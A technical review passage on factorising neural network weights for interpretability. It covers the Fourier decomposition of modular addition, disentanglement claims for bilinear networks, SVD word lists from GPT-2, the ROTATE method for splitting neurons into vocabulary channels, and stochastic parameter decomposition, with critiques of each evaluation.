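The latents would also have to do better than those of autoencoders with random parts, which score almost as well as fully trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a label, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which changes latents to alter the model's behaviour. Matching the usual scores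 would therefore not show that a tensorised autoencoder's latents are meaningful.

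## Arithmetic tasks where the correct factors are known

We can write the whole task of modular addition as a tensor, work out its factors exactly, and compare them with a network's factors. Most photographs and texts have no agreed list of parts to use in such a comparison. Modular addition adds two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$, as on a clock face, where $p=12$ and $9+5=2$. A network that learns it receives two numbers between 0 and $p-1$ and chooses one of $p$ answers.

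### One answer at a time

Take $p=3$. The pairs that add up to 0 are $(0,0)$, $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$. With a row for each first number and a column for each second number, they form the table

$$M_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row and every column contains a single 1, so this is a permutation matrix and all three singular values equal 1. The SVD then allows any set of orthogonal directions. One choice is the one-hot vectors $e_0$, $e_1$ and $e_2$, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere:

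$$M_0=e_0e_0^{\top}+e_1e_2^{\top}+e_2e_1^{\top}$$

Another choice is a constant vector and two waves:

$$M_0=\tfrac13\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac16\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}-\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The one-hot factors have a Hoyer density of 0, and their terms are the three sums $0+0$, $1+2$ and $2+1$. The other vectors are proportional to a constant, and to a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle in three steps. Their densities are 1, 0.87 and 0.57, respectively. Both versions are valid SVDs (the minus sign can move into one of the vectors), and the same choice exists for every answer and every $p$.

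### All the answers together

Stacking the tables for all $p$ answers gives a tensor with $T_{abk}=1$ if $a+b=k$ and 0 otherwise. Let $\omega=e^{2\pi i/p}$, a complex number whose $p$-th power is 1. Then

$$T_{abk}=\frac1p\sum_{r=0}^{p-1}\omega^{ra}\,\omega^{rb}\,\omega^{-rk}$$

The three powers multiply to $\omega^{r(a+b-k)}$. If $k$ is the correct answer, every term is 1 and the sum is $p$. Otherwise the terms are spread evenly around a circle and cancel. For $p=3$, for example, $1+\omega+\omega^2=0$.

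This is a CP decomposition with one term per frequency $r$, and its factors are Fourier vectors such as $(1,\omega^r,\omega^{2r},\dots)$. The $p$ vectors for each index are orthogonal, so all three k-ranks equal $p$. Kruskal's condition, $3p\ge2p+2$, holds for every $p\ge2$, so the decomposition into $p$ terms is unique up to reordering and rescaling.

Two of the tables are enough to exclude the one-hot vectors. The matrix $M_1M_0^{-1}$ shifts every number up by one, and the factors must be its eigenvectors. Fourier vectors are eigenvectors because the shift only multiplies them by a constant, whereas it moves the 1 in a one-hot vector to a different position.

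Every entry of a Fourier vector has absolute value 1, so its density over the input numbers is exactly 1 for any $p$. The factors of modular addition are therefore as dense as possible.

The same tensor also has a localised decomposition, but it is longer. *Learning words in groups* (2025) writes operations of this kind as a sum with one term per pair of inputs, here $e_a\otimes e_b\otimes e_{a+b}$. This sum has 9 terms for $p=3$ and 9,409 for $p=97$, while the Fourier decomposition has 3 and 97. Kruskal's theorem doesn't rule out the longer decomposition, because the theorem only excludes alternatives with the same number of terms as the Fourier one.

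There is a good reason to prefer the shorter version. A list of all pairs can represent any table of answers, including a random one, so its form doesn't depend on the rule being addition. The Fourier factors do depend on it. If we collect the values for one number $a$ at all frequencies in a vector $W(a)=(1,\omega^a,\omega^{2a},\dots)$, then multiplying entry by entry gives

$$W(a)\odot W(b)=W(a+b)$$

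Someone with only these vectors could fill in the whole addition table. *Harmonics of Learning* (2023) generalises this procedure to recover the multiplication table of an unknown group from a network's weights, if the weights match the group's Fourier transform.

### What deleting a factor does

The Fourier terms can naturally be called disentangled because they are orthogonal and their contributions add up, but deleting one doesn't remove the ability to do any particular sum. For example, suppose $p=97$ and we delete the frequencies $r$ and $-r$. The correct answer's score falls from 1 to 95/97 and no wrong answer's score rises above 2/97, so all 9,409 sums still come out right.

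In fact, for a prime $p$, a single pair of nonzero frequencies is enough. Its contribution to answer $k$ is

$$\frac2p\cos\frac{2\pi r(a+b-k)}{p}$$

which is largest only at $k=a+b$. The margin is small, since for $p=97$ the closest wrong answers score 99.8% as much as the correct one, and additional frequencies widen it. As we delete frequencies, accuracy therefore stays at 100% until no nonzero frequency is left, when all the answers tie.

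By contrast, deleting the one-hot term $e_{40}\otimes e_{50}\otimes e_{90}$ removes only the sum $40+50$. If we want a network to forget individual sums, these localised one-hot factors are the disentangled ones. The Fourier factors instead separate the steps of a method that every sum shares. Although modular addition has a unique shortest decomposition, whether its factors count as disentangled depends on which functions we want to separate.

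### Real weights and three units per frequency

Each hidden unit of a bilinear layer is one CP term. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) makes this connection for modular addition with one-hot inputs. If the weights could be complex, one unit per frequency would be enough.

Networks normally have real weights, which can only represent the frequencies $r$ and $-r$ together, as the cosine above. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, show that this cosine has a real CP rank of three. We can write it with three units by using

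$$\cos(\alpha+\beta+\gamma)=\frac43\sum_{j=0}^{2}\cos\!\left(\alpha+\delta_1+\tfrac{2\pi j}{3}\right)\cos\!\left(\beta+\delta_2+\tfrac{2\pi j}{3}\right)\cos\!\left(\gamma+\delta_3+\tfrac{2\pi j}{3}\right)$$

where $\alpha=2\pi ra/p$, $\beta=2\pi rb/p$ and $\gamma=-2\pi rk/p$. The identity holds for any shifts $\delta_1,\delta_2,\delta_3$ that add up to zero, so there are infinitely many sets of three units for the same cosine.

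The individual factors are therefore no longer unique when the weights are real. The tensor still determines the plane of sines and cosines at each frequency, because pairing the complex terms gives that plane. The three units in a plane aren't separable either, because each also produces unwanted waves, such as one that depends on $a+b+k$. These waves cancel only when all three units are present, so deleting one unit damages the whole frequency.

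### Whether training keeps factors apart

Nema and colleagues ask whether bilinear networks find separable factors by themselves. They call a network's learned operator structurally disentangled if it splits into orthogonal, independent components that match the structure of the task. The last condition matters because the one-hot terms and the Fourier terms of the addition tensor are both orthogonal, so orthogonality alone cannot distinguish them.

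They argue that training a bilinear layer doesn't mix such components. Their derivation concerns a single interaction matrix $Q=UV^{\top}$ and a target $Q^\star$. Training reduces $\tfrac12\lVert Q-Q^\star\rVert_F^2$ by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so

$$\dot Q=-(Q-Q^\star)VV^{\top}-UU^{\top}(Q-Q^\star)$$

where the dot means the rate of change. They write the target's SVD as $\sum_i s_iu_iv_i^{\top}$ and assume that the learned matrix has the form $\sum_i c_iu_iv_i^{\top}$ with the same directions. The equation then splits into one equation per component:

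$$\dot c_i=-(a_i^2+b_i^2)(c_i-s_i)$$

with $a_i=\lVert U^{\top}u_i\rVert$ and $b_i=\lVert V^{\top}v_i\rVert$. Each coefficient moves towards its own target, and no cross term $u_iv_j^{\top}$ appears. If someone later sets $s_1$ to zero and continues training, only $c_1$ changes.

The derivation assumes much of this conclusion, because it starts from a matrix without cross terms and shows that none develop. It also requires the $u_i$ to be eigenvectors of $UU^{\top}$ and the $v_i$ to be eigenvectors of $VV^{\top}$, which the assumed form of $Q$ doesn't guarantee.

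Nema and colleagues justify the alignment by assuming that the initial weights are small. This is reasonable if the singular values differ. While the weights are close to zero, component $i$ grows in proportion to $e^{s_it}$, so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates. If the singular values are equal, all the components grow at the same rate and the initial random mixture persists.

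The tables of modular addition have equal singular values, so their singular directions aren't uniquely defined, and whether there is "no mixing" depends on which ones we choose. For example, let the target be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, for which the axes and the diagonals are both valid singular directions, and suppose that partway through training $Q$ is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.1. Then $Q$ has no cross terms along the axes, but along the diagonals $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both coefficients are 0.5 and the cross terms are 0.4.

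The derivation also covers one matrix at a time, while a network that learns modular addition has to fit $p$ tables with the same hidden units. Here the third index helps. In a CP model, each of a unit's three coefficients for a given frequency initially grows in proportion to the product of the other two. If all three equal $x$ and the target's weight is 1, then

$$\dot x=x^2,\qquad x(t)=\frac{x_0}{1-x_0t}$$

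Two frequencies that start at 0.02 and 0.01 in the same unit reach about 1 and 0.02 at $t=49$, so their ratio rises from 2 to about 50. With a matrix, the corresponding equation is $\dot x=x$, so the ratio would stay at 2.

Yarotsky and colleagues prove the full result for complex weights, in the limit where the initial weights shrink to zero. Each pair of a hidden unit and a frequency would become large on its own at a time that depends on the random initial weights. The pair with the earliest time grows first, and its unit and frequency are then unavailable to other pairs. The process repeats with the next available pair. The network therefore learns whole Fourier terms one at a time, in random order, and each reduces the loss by $1/p$ of its original value. This is a stronger argument for non-mixing than the matrix derivation because it doesn't assume alignment, though it applies only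 to training with squared error on every pair of numbers.

For real weights, the paper gives a conjecture and an example. In a run with $p=5$ and seven units, three units joined each pair of nonzero frequencies one at a time, and the earlier units kept changing as later ones joined. Training kept the frequencies separate, but it did not keep units that shared a frequency separate from each other.

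### The spectra of trained networks

Nema and colleagues trained bilinear networks on addition modulo 97 and compared them with two gated types, SwiGLU and GeGLU, and with networks that use ReLU, tanh or sigmoid. Each network had 64 hidden units and an embedding of 32 values for each input number.

For each answer, Nema and colleagues took the table of scores over all input pairs and applied a Fourier transform to both inputs. They divided the power at each pair of frequencies by the total to get proportions $P$, then computed the entropy $H=-\sum P\ln P$. If the power is spread equally over $n$ entries, $H=\ln n$. The true table's power is spread equally over 97 entries, so its entropy is 4.57. The bilinear network scored about 3.5, and the ReLU and sigmoid networks scored below 2. They conclude that the bilinear network recovered the structure of addition and that the ReLU network memorised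 a few isolated frequencies.

However, the bilinear network can't have recovered the true table, which has rank 97. Its embeddings have 32 values, so each of its tables has rank at most 32. If all the power lies on matching frequencies, at most 32 entries can be nonzero, which limits the entropy to $\ln32\approx3.47$. The highest score this network could reach with a clean spectrum is therefore about 3.5, which corresponds to about a third of the frequencies.

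Low entropy isn't good evidence of memorisation either. A single pair of frequencies gives an entropy of only $\ln2\approx0.69$, yet is enough to answer every sum correctly. Nema and colleagues trained on 90% of the pairs and set training to stop once accuracy on the remaining 10% reached 99.9%. A network that meets this standard has learned a rule that extends to new pairs.

Other work also suggests that sparse spectra are a normal way to solve such tasks. The networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) learned the operation of a group with 120 elements. Their embeddings had a rank of only 17 out of a possible 120, corresponding to two of the group's representations, which are the counterparts of frequencies. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) give a compressed account of the ReLU layer in a modular-addition model, describing it as carrying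 out numerical integration. A ReLU layer can therefore have an orderly explanation even though it has no exact interaction matrix.

Adding the same number to every score can also change the entropy, even though it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, adding 1 to every entry of the true tables puts nearly all the power at frequency zero and lowers the entropy from 4.57 to about 0.10. Nema and colleagues describe subtracting row and column means for multiplication but not for addition, so some of the difference between architectures could come from such offsets.

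The results for multiplication have a similar problem. About 25 directions contained 90% of the sum of the squared singular values of the bilinear network's tables. Nema and colleagues interpret this as a low-rank factorisation of the multiplication table. But modulo a prime, each nonzero number has one partner that gives a particular nonzero answer, so the true table for that answer is a permutation of the 96 nonzero numbers. After centring, it has 95 equal singular values and one tiny one, so 90% would require 86 directions. The rank of 25 mainly reflects the 32-value embedding. A low-rank table may still give the right answers, but it isn't closer to the true operator.

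The correct factors for multiplication are also waves. Every nonzero number modulo $p$ is a power of a suitable base, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo $p-1$. The factors are smooth when we list the numbers by exponent, but they look like noise in the usual order, so visual inspection could easily miss them.

### Forgetting one of two functions

Unlearning, or removing one ability from a trained network while keeping the rest, is a more direct test of whether the network's functions are separable. In one experiment, Nema and colleagues trained networks on the sum of two products, $60(u_1\cdot x)(v_1\cdot z)+60(u_2\cdot x)(v_2\cdot z)$, and then continued training on the second product alone. A perfect network would finish with a score of 0 for the first product and 60 for the second.

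When the directions of the two products were orthogonal, the bilinear, SwiGLU and GeGLU networks suppressed the first product and kept the second at about 60, while the ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks scored only about 30 for the second. When the products were identical, the scores of the bilinear, SwiGLU and GeGLU networks dropped from about 120 to 60, as they should, while the other three networks never scored above about 50.

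The scores may exaggerate the difference. Nema and colleagues calculated them from the weights for a bilinear network, but for the others they used $u_2$ and $v_2$ as inputs and recorded the output. The training inputs were normalised random vectors with 32 entries. If their length is 1, a typical product $(u_2\cdot x)(v_2\cdot z)$ is about 1/32 in size, and the target is about 2. The correct output in the test is 60, far outside the training range. A ReLU network could fit the training data well, keep the two products separate and still score 30 because it extrapolates badly.

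The earlier experiment, with two interactions that share one of three input blocks, avoids this problem by measuring correlations with the output on ordinary inputs. Besides removing units, the team continued training with only the second interaction as the target. The bilinear network's correlation with the first interaction fell to near zero within 500 steps while its correlation with the second stayed high, but the first interaction persisted in the ReLU network. When the team trained the networks to get the first interaction wrong and the second right, the bilinear network again lost more of the first interaction for each unit of damage to the second. The advantage held for interactions of rank 1, 2 and 4.

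This is the best evidence in the paper that bilinear networks can separate functions. But both networks were trained with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. Mixed units can also compute $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, using $x_1+t\,x_3$ in place of $x_1$ and $x_4-t\,x_2$ in place of $x_4$, but they need extra weights of total size $2|t|$. The penalty therefore favours the separate units, which use fewer inputs, and it is unclear how much of the separation would remain without it.

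In this task the separable functions are also localised, because each interaction involves only two of the three blocks. A useful control would be to rotate the inputs randomly before training. The two interactions would be just as separable, but each would spread over all the inputs, and the L1 penalty would no longer favour the right units. If the bilinear network still separated them, the result would apply to dense factors as well.

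### Applying a rule many times

Nema and colleagues also expect a network that has learned the true operator to remain accurate when its rule is applied repeatedly. They trained networks to map each number on a cycle of 400 to the next one and collected the predicted probabilities in a 400 by 400 matrix. They used powers of this matrix to predict many steps ahead. The bilinear network stayed accurate for about 80 steps, and the GeGLU and SwiGLU networks lasted almost as long. The ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks failed within ten steps.

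This difference probably doesn't come from multiplication. The network's second input identifies the function, and there was only one function, so the bilinear network just multiplied the first input by constants. This makes its scores linear in the embedding. The test also depends on confidence. If a network predicts each individual step correctly, multiplying all its scores by a large number makes the matrix almost a perfect permutation. This doesn't change its one-step answers, but it lets the network predict far more steps.

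In the continuous-motion tests, the bilinear networks had the form of the rule built in. For rotations, each training target was the current orientation $q$ (a quaternion, four numbers describing a rotation) plus a small bilinear function of $q$ and the angular velocity. The bilinear, SwiGLU and GeGLU networks kept the length of $q$ close to 1 over 200 steps, while the ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks drifted. The first three also preserved area better in a simulated fluid flow.

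Even with a perfect copy of the rotation rule, though, the length of $q$ would grow. With a time step of 0.1, each update multiplies the length by $\sqrt{1+0.0025\lVert\omega\rVert^2}$, where $\omega$ here is the angular velocity. At a speed of 1 radian per unit of time, the length would grow by about 28% over 200 steps. A nearly constant length therefore requires slower rotation or a network that departs slightly from its training rule, so it isn't a reliable measure of whether the network recovered the rule.

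Independent work supports the more general idea that multiplication suits tasks with a changing state. In *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) argue from theory and experiments that multiplying the hidden state by the input is a natural way for a recurrent network to track a state. They write the weights of this update as a CP decomposition and show that more terms let the network simulate machines with more states. The modular-addition tensor is one such update, with $a$ as the current state, $b$ as the input and $k$ as the next state.

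## Factors of the weights of standard networks

Most deployed networks are neither bilinear nor tensor trains. They have nonlinearities between their weight matrices, so no single array of coefficients describes what several layers compute together. Researchers can still factorise one matrix, or one neuron's weights, and check whether the factors have a recognisable meaning. They can also search for factors by testing which parts of the weights the network needs on each input.

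### Word lists from singular vectors

A transformer, the architecture of most language models, keeps a vector called the residual stream for each position in a text, and every layer adds its output to this vector. At the end, an unembedding matrix $U$ converts the vector into a score for each token (a word or piece of a word). Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Many weight matrices take the residual stream as input or add to it, so they have singular vectors with the same number of entries. Multiplying such a singular vector $w$ by $U$ also gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens form a word list.

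In 2022, two researchers did this for GPT-2, an early language model. They took the SVD of the matrices in its MLP layers, which process each position separately, and of the matrices that determine what each attention head copies between positions. One late head gave separate lists of words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another head, one direction had words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. The list for the first singular vector usually contained just the most common words.

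They first judged coherence by hand, labelling 40 directions for each of the 24 MLP layers of GPT-2 medium and accepting a direction if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme. They then asked GPT-3 to name a theme for each list and used a second prompt to accept or reject the answer. By this measure, about 70–80% of the first 30 directions were interpretable across three sizes of GPT-2. They accepted more directions from the middle of the ordering when labelling by hand, but the automated labels showed no such pattern. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and the second prompt corrected this only partly.

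Random Gaussian matrices gave lists with no themes, so the unembedding matrix alone can't explain the themes. But this control doesn't show that the singular vectors are the right directions. A more closely matched control would randomly rotate the top 30 singular vectors among themselves. If the rotated vectors gave equally coherent lists, the themes would come from the subspace as a whole, not from the specific SVD axes. Orthogonality is another reason for doubt, because a network in superposition represents more concepts than the SVD has directions.

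The examples also came mostly from late layers, where the lists are clearest. In the earliest layers of GPT-2 medium, most directions had no recognisable theme.

Deleting a direction gives evidence that doesn't depend on interpreting lists. On a prompt that called for "fire", removing the fire direction from one head lowered the word's probability much more than removing other directions did. However, deleting a direction from a single head or MLP layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

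### Size of weight and size of effect

Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches an input along each direction, but not how large the inputs are in that direction. If a matrix has singular values 10 and 1, and typical inputs have a component of 0.05 along the first direction and 2 along the second, the first direction contributes 0.5 to the output and the second contributes 2. Looking only at the direction with the largest singular value would therefore miss most of the matrix's output on typical inputs.

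Direct evidence that small singular values can matter comes from *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025), which compares the spectra of trained transformers with those expected of random matrices. The smallest singular values, as well as the largest, depart clearly from the random spectrum. Where they do, their singular vectors also overlap considerably with the main directions of the activations.

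Researchers have kept using the SVD despite these problems. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits attention heads and MLP layers into singular directions and tests them on standard tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) emphasises that the SVD needs no training and works on the model's own weights, whereas sparse autoencoders only approximate what the model does. This is an advantage, but it doesn't favour the SVD over other exact factorisations, since infinitely many sums of rank-one matrices reproduce the same weights.

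### Convolutional weights

In an image network, a convolutional layer's weights form a tensor with four indices: output channel, input channel, filter height and filter width. Applying the SVD requires first flattening this tensor into a matrix. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to do this.

For a layer with 256 input channels, 512 filters of 3 by 3 pixels and a padded input grid of 16 by 16, the first method turns each filter into a row, giving a 512 by 2,304 matrix. The same matrix applies to every patch of the image. The second method produces the same outputs but describes the layer's action on the whole image at once, so it repeats each filter at all 196 positions and needs a 100,352 by 65,536 matrix.

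The two matrices have very different factors, though. With one row per filter, an input singular vector covers a single 3 by 3 patch, so it is localised in the image. With the whole-image matrix, the singular vectors can be waves that extend across the whole image if its edges wrap around. Praggastis and colleagues use one row per filter because this preserves the fact that a convolution treats every patch alike. That is a sensible reason, but the locality comes from the flattening, so it isn't a discovery about the network.

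They prefer singular vectors to individual channels because singular vectors reflect correlations between filters, and because they want to find what is important to the network before attaching human concepts to it. Brown reports that in VGG-16, an image classifier, the top singular direction was systematically less interpretable than the others. It tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture common to many classes, much as GPT-2's first direction yields a list of common words. In his qualitative judgement, singular directions were only sometimes more interpretable than channels.

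Voss and co-authors had used NMF on image-network weights in *Visualizing Weights* (2021), with the more modest aim of drawing them. A channel may receive weights from hundreds of earlier channels, too many to draw, so they grouped the earlier channels into a few factors and drew the weights from each group. Because weights can be negative, only the grouping is non-negative, as the parts are in PandA.

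### Splitting one neuron into word groups

ROTATE starts from a single neuron instead of a whole matrix. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, apply it to gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has three weight vectors. For an input $x$, the neuron adds

$$\sigma(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

to the residual stream, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity. Each vector gives a word list through $U$, but for most neurons the list mixes several themes. ROTATE looks for nearby directions whose scores are concentrated on fewer tokens.

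It measures concentration by excess kurtosis. For token scores $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$,

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z)=\operatorname{mean}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{s}\right)^4\right]-3$$

Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a normal distribution zero. For a vocabulary of 100 words, a vector that scores 1 on one word and 0 on the rest then has a kurtosis of about 95. If it scores 1 on ten words, the kurtosis is about 5.1, and if it scores 1 on fifty, the kurtosis is −2. Kurtosis doesn't depend on what the words mean, so ten unrelated words give the same 5.1 as ten words about horses.

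Avrahamy and colleagues have two reasons to connect kurtosis with meaning. First, earlier researchers had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that promote a single concept. The median kurtosis of these neurons was at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and at the 95th in OLMo-7B. Some connection is unsurprising, because these neurons stand out for the clear themes in their word lists. Second, kurtosis in OLMo-2 was near zero at the start of training and rose sharply early on, especially in the middle and final layers.

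### How ROTATE works

To find one direction $v$, called a vocabulary channel, the method reflects $w$ in a learned mirror plane and minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\lambda\log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\bigr)+1-\frac{w\cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The first term rewards concentration, and the rest penalises moving away from $w$. The method then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so they no longer count towards the kurtosis, and starts again from $w$. It does this 50 times. Without masking, nearly every run returns to the same direction. The team also had to mask "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in training and whose extreme vectors otherwise skew the search.

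A single reflection can turn $w$ into any other vector of the same length, so ROTATE searches over directions one at a time. The channels it finds need not be orthogonal, although the name suggests a rotation to a better set of axes. In the best setting of the hyperparameter search, pairs of channels from the same neuron had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.22.

This also means that the split isn't a factorisation in the sense of CP or the SVD. A matrix has a rank and singular values, but a single vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, and nothing in the vector determines which one to use. Apart from the weights, all the structure ROTATE uses comes from the unembedding matrix. The fifty channels together reconstruct the direction of $w$ with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but many sets of fifty vectors could do that.

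One neuron in Gemma-2-2B-it has input channels for "until" and for words such as "negative". Its activation is strongly negative on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817" and positive on code and formal text about signs and comparisons. Its output channels include "wasn't" and "didn't", which it promotes when its activation is negative. The channels clearly describe this neuron better than a single mixed list does.

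### Testing the channels on text

Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The search for channels needs no data, but describing them does, because a language model wrote each description from the channel's top 50 tokens and the texts that activated it most.

The faithfulness test used 80 sentences written by a language model, 40 that fitted a channel's description and 40 that did not. The channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more. In the completeness test, a judge saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the description of the best-matching channel from five. The other four descriptions came from different neurons, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

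The comparison used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the same models' activations. For each neuron, the team took the 15 autoencoder latents most aligned with its weights and described them in two ways. The table gives the better of the two scores.

| Layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, autoencoder | Faithfulness, random | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, autoencoder |
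|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama, 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma, 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

ROTATE scores highest in every comparison, but more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The random baseline passed 17–25% of the time, when it should pass only about 5% of the time at this significance threshold if the two sets of sentences didn't differ systematically. This may be because sentences that fit a specific description, almost regardless of what it is, activate a neuron more than neutral sentences do.

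The completeness test may favour ROTATE slightly, because ROTATE had up to 50 channels to match with each text, while the autoencoders had 15 latents. The test also doesn't require the judge to tell a neuron's channels apart, since the wrong answers all describe other neurons.

Two simpler methods did badly on small samples of Gemma neurons. Splitting a neuron's own token list into consecutive groups of 50 gave a faithfulness of 0.10. FastICA, a standard form of independent component analysis, reached 0.25, which is no better than chance. ROTATE's scores therefore don't come just from splitting up the token list.

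Deleting a channel from the neuron's input weights reduced its activation towards zero on texts assigned to that channel and left it nearly unchanged on texts assigned to other channels. This partly follows from how the team assigned the texts. Each text went to the channel $v$ with the largest $v\cdot x$, and deleting a channel of length 1 changes $w\cdot x$ by $-(w\cdot v)(v\cdot x)$. The drop to nearly zero still means that one channel accounts for almost all of the neuron's response to a text. Repeating the test with random directions that have the same similarity to $w$ would show how unusual this is.

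On the output side, the team inserted the neuron's output vector into a prompt that made the model describe it in words. Deleting a channel made its top tokens appear 87–90% less often, while deleting a different channel made them appear 14–24% more often on average, with a large spread.

Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channel descriptions into a description of the whole neuron. A language-model judge compared these with descriptions based on the texts that activate the neuron most. On moderately strong activations, ranked 100 to 500, ROTATE's descriptions won 63–69% of comparisons against the strongest such baseline. On the strongest activations, they roughly tied with a baseline that also used the neuron's word list. This practical benefit doesn't depend on the channels being the neuron's true parts.

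### Is concentration evidence when the method optimises for it?

The ROTATE search maximises kurtosis, so high kurtosis in a channel is not evidence of meaning. The rise in kurtosis while OLMo-2 trained is better evidence, because the training objective did not directly reward it. A coherent word list is also weak evidence, because a direction close to one token's vector usually gives high scores to related tokens. The search could find "ride, riding, rides" by moving towards "ride", even if the neuron has little to do with riding.

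In a sample from Gemma, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the neuron's own list, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues present this as a sign that ROTATE finds words that the ordinary list hides, but randomly chosen tokens would also have a median rank near the middle. The channels' top tokens do have some connection to the neuron's list, because 2.9% of them were in its top 200, compared with less than 0.1% expected for random tokens. The median could also be misleading if many channels suppress tokens instead of promoting them.

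Stability across runs isn't conclusive either. Four runs on the same neurons found similar channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9, but they all used the same unembedding matrix, which could have led them to the same word groups. The most useful control would be to run ROTATE on random vectors of the same length and compare the coherence of the lists.

The best evidence comes from the tests on text, because ROTATE doesn't optimise for activations. They suggest that many channels describe something that activates the neuron, though the random baseline's pass rate makes the exact share uncertain. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that ROTATE can only find structure that aligns with the vocabulary. Some neurons regulate the model's confidence or track position, and a word list would miss what they do.

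### Components that the network can do without

Parameter decomposition uses the network's behaviour to choose the factors. It treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for components that add up to it, with as few as possible needed for each input. Braun and co-authors introduced the original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. Each component was as large as the whole network, and the user had to guess how many were needed for each input. APD also estimated the components' importance from gradients, which can be unreliable.

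Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-size components with rank-one matrices called subcomponents. They write each weight matrix as

$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}U_cV_c^{\top}$$

where $C$ may exceed the rank of $W$. For every input, a small trained network predicts the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent, a number between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

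$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with $g_c=1$ stays intact, while one with $g_c=0$ can shrink by any amount. Training keeps the output close to the original under these random changes, keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to $W$, and penalises high importance.

The random amounts keep the method from missing subcomponents whose effects cancel. If one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that always deleted them together would wrongly treat both as unimportant. With random amounts, the two effects rarely cancel, so the method counts both subcomponents as important.

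### Recovering known mechanisms

The simplest test is the network by Elhage and colleagues that stores five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has five columns, which form a pentagon. The SVD gives two terms, and almost every input uses both. If the pentagon is regular, the two singular values are equal, so the choice of terms is arbitrary. Splitting the matrix into one subcomponent per column works better, because an input with one active feature uses only that feature's column.

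Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) found these five columns, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and an average length within 1% of the correct one. APD's components were about 10% too short. SPD did equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions. Requiring each input to use few parts therefore removed an ambiguity that requiring orthogonality could not remove.

SPD still leaves some freedom in the choice of basis. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a 2 by 2 identity matrix between the layers, SPD split it into two subcomponents that add up to the identity. Nearly every input requires both, so nothing favours one pair of directions over another. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the pair as a single rank-two component. This is reasonable, since only the sum has a definite function, but it means someone has to group the subcomponents afterwards.

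In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons had to approximate 100 functions of the form $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. SPD split the input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. Each subcomponent is localised over inputs, because it is active for only one input feature, but it is spread over many neurons.

The output matrix is more controversial. APD divided it into about 100 components, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that act together as one. Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure beforehand which decomposition was correct, so this part of the experiment doesn't test SPD against a known answer. They argue that SPD's decomposition is better because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly. However, SPD's result depends on the importance penalty. When they set it too high, SPD also split the matrix into roughly one part per feature, although the reconstruction got worse.

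### A small language model

Minimising importance alone can leave two mechanisms in one subcomponent. If two features that never occur together have weight columns $a$ and $-a$, the single rank-one matrix $a(1,-1)$ contains both. Each input needs one subcomponent whether or not the two mechanisms are separated, so minimising importance in SPD does not favour separating them.

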